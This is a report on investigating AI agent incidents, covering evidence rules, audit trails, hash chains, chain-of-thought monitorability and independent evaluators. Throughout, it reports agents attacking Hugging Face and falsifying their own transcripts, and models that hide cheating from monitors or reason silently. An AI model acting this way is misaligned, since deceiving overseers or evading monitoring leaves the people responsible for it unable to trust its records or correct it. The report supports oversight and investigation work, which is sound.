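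Horizon is the clearest evidence that who controls the records can matter more than how hard they are to understand. Fujitsu's staff understood many of the faults, and an outside expert could follow their notes once a court case gave the expert access.

In Benavides, the Highway Patrol had the evidence for about five years but could not read it. Its investigator relied on a Tesla technician, who looked in the wrong place. The plaintiffs could hire people with the right skill but did not have the car's computer, and they made progress only when they had both. A law that gives investigators access to data may therefore achieve little if they have to ask the manufacturer what the data mean.

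The hacker whose skill proved decisive worked outside any official body and had learned by practising on wrecked cars. Manufacturers can prevent such practice. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

In Tempe, investigators had access and skill early, and they produced the best explanation of the three. But most of the legal consequences did not depend on their report. Even a thorough public explanation doesn't guarantee that a court will hold the company responsible, particularly if the company settles first.

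These three famous cases could make it look as though withheld evidence usually comes out in the end, because they are not representative of all disputes over machine evidence. Horizon and Benavides became famous partly because somebody eventually obtained the missing records. If a company's lost data stay lost, the case may end in a quiet settlement, and outsiders cannot count it as a failure of access. Tesla had settled at least four other cases about its driver-assistance technology before trial and had won two in court.

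People could also analyze all of these systems. People had written Horizon's accounting rules. In Tempe, the NTSB could explain the crash without working out why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. It only had to show that the software discarded her tracking history whenever her classification changed. When an AI agent causes an incident, why the model behaved as it did may be the most important question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left long records of what they did and wrote, but investigators also wanted to know why training had produced models that would do it.

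With AI agents, a party can win access to the evidence and still be unable to read it. Even if OpenAI had fully obeyed a court order to give an opponent all 1,300 transcripts that METR received, the opponent could not have read them without its own analysis agents. A sub-postmaster could not have paid for work on the scale of METR's.

### When AI writes the explanation

If the only readable account of an incident comes from an AI, a court has to decide whether to let a jury hear it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, including testimony from an expert who relies on AI. Before the expert testifies, the judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

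Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. In a May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, gives the example of face recognition results presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". That witness can't explain how the program works, and lawyers can't cross-examine the program.

The committee proposed Rule 707 in May 2025 to close the gap. Under the original wording, reproduced in Bexis (2025), "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In the agenda for its next meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments.

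Supporters of a new rule, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, argued that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Without one, a party whose expert might be excluded under Rule 702 could leave the expert out and offer the AI's output alone. A certificate that the output came from a particular program would not solve this, because it would not show that the output was correct.

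Opponents of the proposal had different reasons. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). WLF (2026) objected that "machine-generated" is so vague that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The trial lawyers' association also thought the rule too broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. A former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that comparing AI output to an expert is mistaken, because the output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion.

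That last objection is right about what AI output is, but it doesn't remove the problem. A jury could give an AI's statement that "the corrupted document caused the steering" the same weight as an engineer's, whatever the law calls it. The objection does identify a weakness in treating the two alike, because the other side can ask an engineer what else might explain the incident, and the jury can see whether the engineer struggles to answer. Rule 707 would have a judge check the AI's reliability before the trial, but it could not let the jury see the AI questioned in the same way.

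The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026. The new draft applies only to AI and requires advance notice to the other side. Ordinarily, an expert must also explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. This was a compromise between commenters who wanted to require an expert in every case and those who thought good test results could be enough.

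The draft's explanatory note also says that when nobody can explain a system's reasoning, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown it to be reliable. That party could still show reliability by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and demonstrate, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The note tells judges to ask whether those tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

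The new draft is not yet law and may never become law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of comments, and in June the committee above it also took no action. Technology experts and lawyers were due to examine the draft that autumn, partly to help decide whether the courts need such a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The delay gives the committee time to see how often the problem arises, but judges meanwhile have to handle such evidence under the existing rules.

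The committee limited the rule to AI, which probably also excludes ordinary software like Horizon. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and an accounting program that adds up transactions wrongly may do none of these. The rule also wouldn't give anyone access to missing evidence such as Tesla's snapshot, because it covers only the reliability of an AI's conclusions. Other rules determine who gets the raw data.

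The draft would be hard for an analysis agent to satisfy. A high score on planted faults in cloud software would be little evidence of its reliability in an incident involving deception by other agents, because the circumstances are so different. METR's work shows that a judge might admit some findings from an investigation and exclude others. A judge could reasonably admit the matching of messages to their authors, because METR had measured how often it succeeded and a person could check each match. METR had no comparable error rate for its analysis agents' judgements about whether other agents had been deceptive. A judge who applied the draft strictly would probably exclude those judgements unless an expert had checked them against the transcripts and could defend them under cross-examination.

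## Records that people can read and check

Investigators could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's car had kept a record that people could follow. An AI agent leaves a similar record only if somebody decides in advance what to store and where. Such a record, usually called an audit trail, lists a system's actions in the order they happened so that other people can reconstruct them.

An audit trail must cover the events that mattered, and the system it records must be unable to alter it. It should be tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect a later change, and human-legible, so that a trained person can read and check it without trusting an AI's summary. Many records have only some of these qualities. The crash data in the Benavides case were detailed, but the car marked its own copy for deletion. People could read most of what the agents in the July 2026 break-in wrote, but some of the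 agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) recount in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Early recorders stored little more than the time, the aircraft's navigation data, the position of its control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the heading, speed and altitude that the crew selected on the autopilot. Investigators can compare those settings with what the aircraft did.

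Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed the same device for robots and other autonomous systems. They argued that a continuous record of a robot's sensors and internal state would be critical to finding out how and why it caused an accident, and therefore to deciding who was responsible. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applied the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", a component that applies ethical rules to the robot's choices. If the black box stored the governor's internal states in the moments before an accident, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made the wrong decision.

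That hope depended on internal states that a person can understand, such as "rule 3 forbids this action". A language model's internal states are long lists of numbers, so an investigator could have a complete recording of them and still be unable to interpret it.

In 2022, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard for robot data recorders. It allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. They also hope that robots will use the stored data to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge in a footnote that a robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. The rule is more important for AI agents, because an agent that can read its own log can learn what the log leaves out.

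When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. A recorder with room for 400 entries that writes one a second would hold the last six minutes and 40 seconds. That may be enough for a robot that drops a box, but far too little for the financial advisory firm, whose trouble developed over several weeks. The draft also makes most of the interesting data optional, including sensor readings, movements, and the robot's decisions and reasons. This is understandable, because robots have different sensors, but a manufacturer could comply while recording little beyond the time.

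Winfield's group built working versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) described a plan to test them in staged accidents, with volunteers playing the victims, witnesses and investigators.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these trials, held in Bristol in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered frame that helps the arms lift heavy boxes. Its black box stored 12 values a second, covering muscle signals, the frame's decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Later Paul was lifting a box alone when the frame stopped responding, and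 the box hit him in the face. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the events, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and then read the data.

The investigators explained the second accident with high confidence. Every value had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which meant the frame had lost power, and Paul's account that the frame had stopped responding supported this. They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from storing the muscle signals, so they had little confidence in concluding that he had not. They recommended an alarm for failed sensors and a way to stop the frame from freezing under load.

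The trial's most useful result came from an accidental fault, because the recorded data answered one question but a gap in the record left another open. However, the fault was a total loss of power, which is about the easiest kind to recognise. No second team worked without the black box, so it is unclear how much the data added to the interviews.

### What to keep about an AI agent

A robot's recorder stores measurements, but the events that matter for an AI agent are mostly text: what somebody asked for, what the agent read, and which commands it gave to its tools. Ezell and colleagues list the information that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should keep, grouped into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of tools. They connect each item to the causes it could help confirm or rule out.

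| What to keep | Possible cause it helps test |
|---|---|
| The developer's standing instructions | The instructions encouraged the behaviour |
| The user's request and everything the agent read | The task was ambiguous, or an email or web page contained malicious text |
| Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | A filter missed the malicious text, or the code failed to pass on an error message |
| The model's reasoning, replies and actions | The agent overlooked, misunderstood or ignored something |
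| A log of changes to each version | An update to the training or the code introduced the fault |
| The exact version, its settings and the random seed | Any of the others, because investigators need these to rerun the incident |
| Each tool's version, state and errors | The tool was unavailable, out of date or faulty |

A case from May 2025 shows the value of the first item. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in Grok's standing instructions that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator with a dated history of the instructions can test that explanation in an afternoon by running the same questions with the old and new versions. Without the history, the investigator could just as reasonably suspect a problem in the training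 data.

Tool logs can show that the model was not at fault. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. After the agent makes too many requests, the order system rejects its lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. To the customer, the agent seems to have ignored the order. Someone who reads only the conversation might retrain the model, but an error message in the tool's log would show that the agent never received the order information.

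Even a full activity log can omit information needed to explain an incident. For example, screenshots from an agent that uses a web browser may not show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Some of the missing information, such as account settings or installed software, may exist only on the user's computer, and the developer would have to ask for it.

The list is also mostly about the agent, but investigators need records of the people around it. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, which cover design changes after release, the risks that managers knew of and accepted, and who had to approve a decision or pass on a warning. A transcript of an agent's run could not explain why news of the agents' message board never reached OpenAI's leaders in June 2026.

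### Detecting later changes

Investigators compute a hash, or fingerprint, of a log when they collect it, but this cannot reveal changes somebody made before then. A hash chain protects a log while it is still growing. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries so far.

A toy version is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a shopping agent makes payments of $200, $5,000 and $350. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 31, add the payment, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

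fₙ = (31 × fₙ₋₁ + paymentₙ) mod 97, starting from f₀ = 0

The first entry gives 200, with remainder 6. The second gives 31 × 6 + 5,000 = 5,186, with remainder 45. The third gives 31 × 45 + 350 = 1,745, with remainder 96. Suppose someone later wants to make the $5,000 payment look like $500.

| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Altered payment | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
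| 1 | $200 | 6 | $200 | 6 |
| 2 | $5,000 | 45 | $500 | 7 |
| 3 | $350 | 96 | $350 | 82 |

If the forger changes only the amount, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 where the log has 45. If the forger replaces the 45 with a 7, the third entry no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 82. The forger can change that too, which makes the whole chain consistent again.

The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else already has a copy of the last fingerprint, 96. A company could send its latest fingerprint to a regulator or an insurer every hour. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but the company could no longer secretly rewrite or delete anything older than the last copy it sent. It could still alter newer entries, so a busy system should send copies more often.

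The toy rule is easy to cheat. A payment of $5,097 would also give 45, because 97 divides the difference exactly. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The 2022 draft for robots instead gives each record its own separate checksum, computed with a function that is not cryptographic. The checksum would catch accidental damage, but a person who edited a record could compute a new one.

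No chain can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent had paid $5,000 but reported $500 from the start, the log would contain the fingerprints 6, 7 and 82, and every check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if the agent had made a fourth payment by a route that the logging software didn't cover. To catch either problem, investigators need an independent record of the payments, such as the bank's statement. It also helps if the payment system, rather than the agent, writes the log entry.

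### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock markets have already tried keeping a complete audit trail, at great expense. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, at its lowest point. Automated programs did much of the trading, faster than anyone could follow. Exchanges and brokers had kept records, but in many places and formats, and no regulator had a single record that followed an order from the customer through every market it reached.

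The two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint staff report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. It traced the crash to an unsettled market and a large investor's automated program, which sold 75,000 stock index futures (contracts on the future level of the market) worth about $4.1 billion.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order in US shares and share options, from placement to cancellation or sale. Firms have to report each day's orders by the next morning. But the SEC did not approve the detailed plan until 2016, and the first contractor fell behind and lost the job in 2019. Brokers began reporting only in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

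In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole industry would spend $2.4 billion to set the system up and $1.7 billion a year to run it, including the firms' own reporting costs. By 2024 the central database alone had an annual budget of about $250 million, several times the original estimate for the database. In February 2025, after years of complaints that the database threatened privacy and was a target for hackers, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for splitting the cost between exchanges and brokers. The database was still collecting orders, but the SEC had begun to review its scope and cost.

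If share prices crash again, regulators can now have most of the order records by the following day. It is unclear how much of the five months this would have saved, because the staff also had to interview traders and work out what the orders meant. The database leaves out futures, the market where the trouble began, according to the joint report.

Collecting the records appears to have been only part of the difficulty. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The joint report had not mentioned him, although the futures exchange had recorded his orders. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed. An explanation can be hard to find in a complete record, even when every entry is just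 a price, a quantity and a time.

AI companies could save money by agreeing on a log format early. Much of the expense came from making thousands of firms with their own established systems report in the same way. Agents from different developers already work together on tasks, but each developer can still choose how to log that work.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

An action log can show that an agent made a payment but seldom shows why. The agent's visible reasoning sometimes does, and METR relied on such reasoning to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a large group from AI companies and research institutes, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that systems that "think" in human language offer a valuable chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They also warned that this chance was fragile and asked developers to consider how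 their decisions would affect it.

Events since then have supported the warning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still reported that models had little control over what their visible reasoning contained. By September, safety researchers were saying that the company's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the 2025 warning.

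Two months later, Pachocki co-authored an OpenAI study that helps explain the change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn first in training, are also better at reasoning silently, and some changes to a model's design also improve silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. If they are right, monitoring gets harder largely because of ordinary progress, and a developer could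 not prevent that just by being careful.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has reached a similar conclusion. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

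The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when testers told them to, although this was still difficult to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told. It found that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs a long chain of reasoning.

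A model's ability to do maths without writing out its reasoning only suggests what it could do silently in an incident. But deciding to describe a malicious change as harmless probably takes much less reasoning than 40 minutes of competition maths, so an investigator can no longer assume that a model would have had to write such a decision down.

Visible reasoning is still worth keeping, and investigators can treat it much like testimony. If an agent wrote that it would skip a safety check because the check was slow, investigators have a good lead, which they can test by making the check faster and running the agent again many times. If the skipping stops, the stated reason was probably a real one. If the agent wrote nothing suspicious, that is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong, and the evidence gets weaker as models need to write out less of their reasoning. Developers can also spoil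 this evidence by penalising what a model writes. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for writing about cheating kept cheating but hid it.

### Training models to be more legible

Developers can also train models to explain themselves more clearly. In one training game, a "prover" model writes solutions to maths problems, and a weaker "verifier" model estimates whether each solution is correct. In some rounds the prover has to argue for a wrong answer. This trains the verifier to detect false arguments and the prover to write correct solutions that a weaker reader can check.

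Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024 and found that people with limited time also got better at checking the honest solutions. But the prover solved only 60 percent of grade-school maths problems, compared with 80 percent for a model they trained only to be correct. They called the difference a "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. The first solves the problem, and its solution doesn't have to be readable. The second, the translator, rewrites that solution in a form that is easier to check. In Kim and Lee's test, 57.0 percent of the solver's answers were right, as were 56.9 percent of the translated answers. Their own version of the older method was right 22.3 percent of the time. They did not test whether people found the translations easier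 to read.

The translator has a more serious drawback for investigators. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, so a translator could replace the solver's confused reasoning with a clean argument that the solver never used. That would be fine for checking whether a maths answer is right, but an investigator wants to know how the system arrived at its action. Investigators who use such a tool should keep the original text and treat the translation as commentary.

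Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, work on the original reasoning instead. They have the model answer each question several times, then reward reasoning that makes the answer following it easier to predict. In simplified form, the reward for one attempt is

log(p ÷ p̄) ÷ (length of the answer)

where p is how likely the model finds its answer after its own reasoning, and p̄ is the average likelihood of that answer after each of the sampled pieces of reasoning. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.4 on average. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the reward is zero, because the reasoning contains no information about the choice. A second part of the method penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, so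 that it does not invent a private code.

They tested this on a model they had first trained to be brief, which made its reasoning less informative. An AI judge scored how complete and understandable the reasoning was, and the average on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition maths it recovered only 24 percent of the loss. The new training made the reasoning longer, but accuracy on the two other sets of questions they report stayed the same or improved.

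A harder test used a small coding model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The model cheated 86 percent of the time, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated 27 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 37 percent of the remaining cheating, with few false alarms. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating. In the first test, people might have found the reasoning harder to follow than the AI judge did.

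### Privacy, cost and length

Complete logs of an AI agent contain whatever its users gave it, which may include medical questions, private mail and bank details. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing incident reports with personal details removed, while developers keep the full logs for investigators. They also suggest that developers delete logs after a standard period, but keep them longer where agents handle something risky, such as people's money. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored.

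A 30-day limit on keeping logs is too short for slow incidents. If an assistant gives bad financial advice for ten weeks before anyone complains, the logs from the first weeks will be gone, along with the evidence of what started it. Replacing names with codes would allow longer storage, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research on identifying people even in such data.

A hash chain can make deletion less damaging if the software chains only the hashes, or fingerprints, of the entries and stores the entries separately. If a customer asks the company to delete a conversation, the chain can still be verified, and an investigator can see that an entry is missing at that point. For short entries such as phone numbers, the software has to add a random number before computing the fingerprint and delete that number together with the entry. Otherwise anyone with the fingerprint could try every possible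 phone number until one matched. The investigator still cannot read the deleted text, so the company has to decide for which customers privacy matters more than keeping the text.

Text logs are cheap to store. At about four bytes per token, the 3.9 billion tokens assumed earlier for the July transcripts would take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Screenshots and old versions of a model need far more space, and a company with millions of users has to keep many logs that nobody will ever need. The larger expense is probably building logging software that agents cannot reach, keeping clocks synchronized, and creating a common format. Companies may also hesitate because a thorough record of their own failures could help someone sue them. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages documentation.

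None of this makes a log short enough to read. A flight recorder that stored 1,000 measurements once a second would produce 36 million numbers in ten hours. Investigators wouldn't need to read them one by one, because each measurement has a fixed meaning and a computer can draw the altitude as a line on a graph. An agent's transcript can't be condensed this way, so it could take years to read even if a trained person could understand every sentence. The training that makes reasoning more informative also tends to make it longer.

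Records are easier to check if they keep the important facts in fixed fields next to the text: the time, the tool, the kind of action, the amount of money, and who approved it. Ordinary software can sort and search these fields without AI. One person would need about 1,100 working days to read the whole 100-million-word log. If a search of the fields finds 400 payments to outside accounts, and the investigator reads 250 words around each, the total is 100,000 words, which takes just over one six-hour day to read.

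Searching a log by field works when investigators know what to search for. Logs have a field for payments, but none for flattery, deception, or a warning that an agent considered sending and didn't. To find these, a person or an AI has to read the text itself, and beyond a certain length, it will be an AI. The log should then give each entry a permanent number, and investigators should require the AI to cite those numbers for every claim, so that a person can open the original entry and the ones around it.

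## Independent investigators: access, law and practice

When an AI cites a log entry, an investigator can read that entry only if whoever holds the log allows it. Aviation solved this problem decades ago through a treaty and national laws. Air-accident investigators still learn much of what they know about an aircraft from its manufacturer, but the manufacturer cannot refuse the investigation or write its conclusions.

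### How air-accident boards use a manufacturer's experts

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer can each send a representative, who can bring advisers, often engineers from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives can examine the wreckage and other relevant evidence, and comment on the draft report. The lead country must then amend the report or, if they ask, attach their comments.

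Annex 13, like the NTSB, leaves blame to separate proceedings. The investigating body must also be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator may have approved the design or procedure that failed.

In the United States, the NTSB gets outside help through its "party system". It invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join an investigation as parties. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is always a party. The parties' engineers work in groups under an NTSB investigator. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and they need the NTSB's permission to release information. They may submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

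The known weakness is that the companies with the most knowledge are often the ones that victims' families will sue. RAND researchers who reviewed the system for the NTSB around 2000 warned that this conflict of interest could compromise investigations. They wanted the NTSB to make more use of experts from universities and government laboratories.

In an earlier case, the manufacturer supplied crucial evidence and the NTSB decided what it meant. In 1994 a USAir Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Two years later, a Boeing engineer studying test data noticed that a jammed valve could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. Boeing passed this on but still argued that the pilot had probably pressed the wrong pedal. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed.

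The NTSB can also discipline a party. In 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details of the investigation into a panel blowout on a 737 MAX, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigation's records. The board could risk losing Boeing's goodwill because federal law lets it inspect evidence and issue subpoenas when it investigates the next accident. Its political independence is less secure. President Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025, before his term had ended.

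### What would carry over to AI

An AI board could copy most of these rules. It could have a legal right to the evidence, use the developer's engineers under its direction, and leave questions of blame to the courts. It could also benefit from having parties with conflicting interests. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held records that the other lacked. A board with both companies as parties could have compared their records from the start, and OpenAI could not have decided which dates the board was allowed to study.

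Evidence would be harder to secure. Police can guard wreckage in a field, but a model and its logs are usually on the developer's machines, and the developer may change or delete them during routine business. A board would need the power to order a company to preserve them within hours.

An airliner may stay in service for decades, whereas a developer may replace an AI model before a 12-month investigation is over. The report could still be useful if it found a fault in how the company trains or supervises models, because the next model may have the same fault. But a board would probably also need to publish early findings, as the NTSB does when a defect may affect other aircraft.

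There are also few specialists. A board that hired only people with no connection to any AI company might lack the skill to interpret a training run, while relying on former employees would create conflicts of interest. The party system partly solves this, because the board's staff need only enough expertise to question the developer's engineers, not to do their jobs.

### METR's proposal for investigating a model's behaviour

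Unlike investigators of a failed aircraft part, investigators of an AI agent may need to find out why it chose a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model knowingly worked against its developer, because the model may have misunderstood the task. Researchers who have looked more closely at alarming behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The post calls this follow-up work "model forensics".

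On 28 July 2026, METR proposed a procedure for investigating a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

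The researchers would first establish what the agents did, under which conditions and safeguards, and how their reasoning changed. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for what in training caused the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would remove that cause.

To answer these questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run every model involved. Running the models would let investigators change one condition at a time, such as whether the agents' tasks were possible.

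METR also wanted investigators to search the training data with classifiers, AI models that label each example according to, say, whether the agent broke into something. That would show how often similar behaviour occurred during training and whether the training rewarded it. A stronger test is an ablation, in which researchers retrain the model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model can be extremely expensive, so investigators might have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, which may not behave in the same way.

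The proposal is sensible about causes, but it would not make investigators less dependent on AI. Nobody could read all the training data, so people would have to trust a classifier's counts or check a sample of its answers by hand. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones so that the public learns the basic facts sooner. It did this narrower kind of investigation at OpenAI the following month, without access to the training data or the main model.

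### Who may enter, publish and redact

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

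| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
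| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can still have some material removed from them, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

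OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95 percent of the agents in the July break-in ran on such a model, so under these terms the public might have learned very little from Transluce about the model's behaviour. As an internal safeguard, the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI's foundation will receive the full report, but this does not help outsiders.

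Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader assessment that covers training, testing and internal use. But Apollo can publish what employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). NTSB investigators learn about ignored warnings and poor supervision through interviews, and a company may be least willing to confirm an employee's account of such problems. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an account, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

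OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows delays before publication. A short delay can protect the public if a report reveals a weakness that attackers could use, but without a firm limit, a company could hold back a finding until it no longer matters. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but argues that it does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than the promised access.

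The first results from Anthropic suggest that wider access may not lead to more public evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement.

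METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic's reason for the omissions was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a report on how quickly AI is accelerating research. But readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, whoever makes them. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, but the essay gives a personal view.

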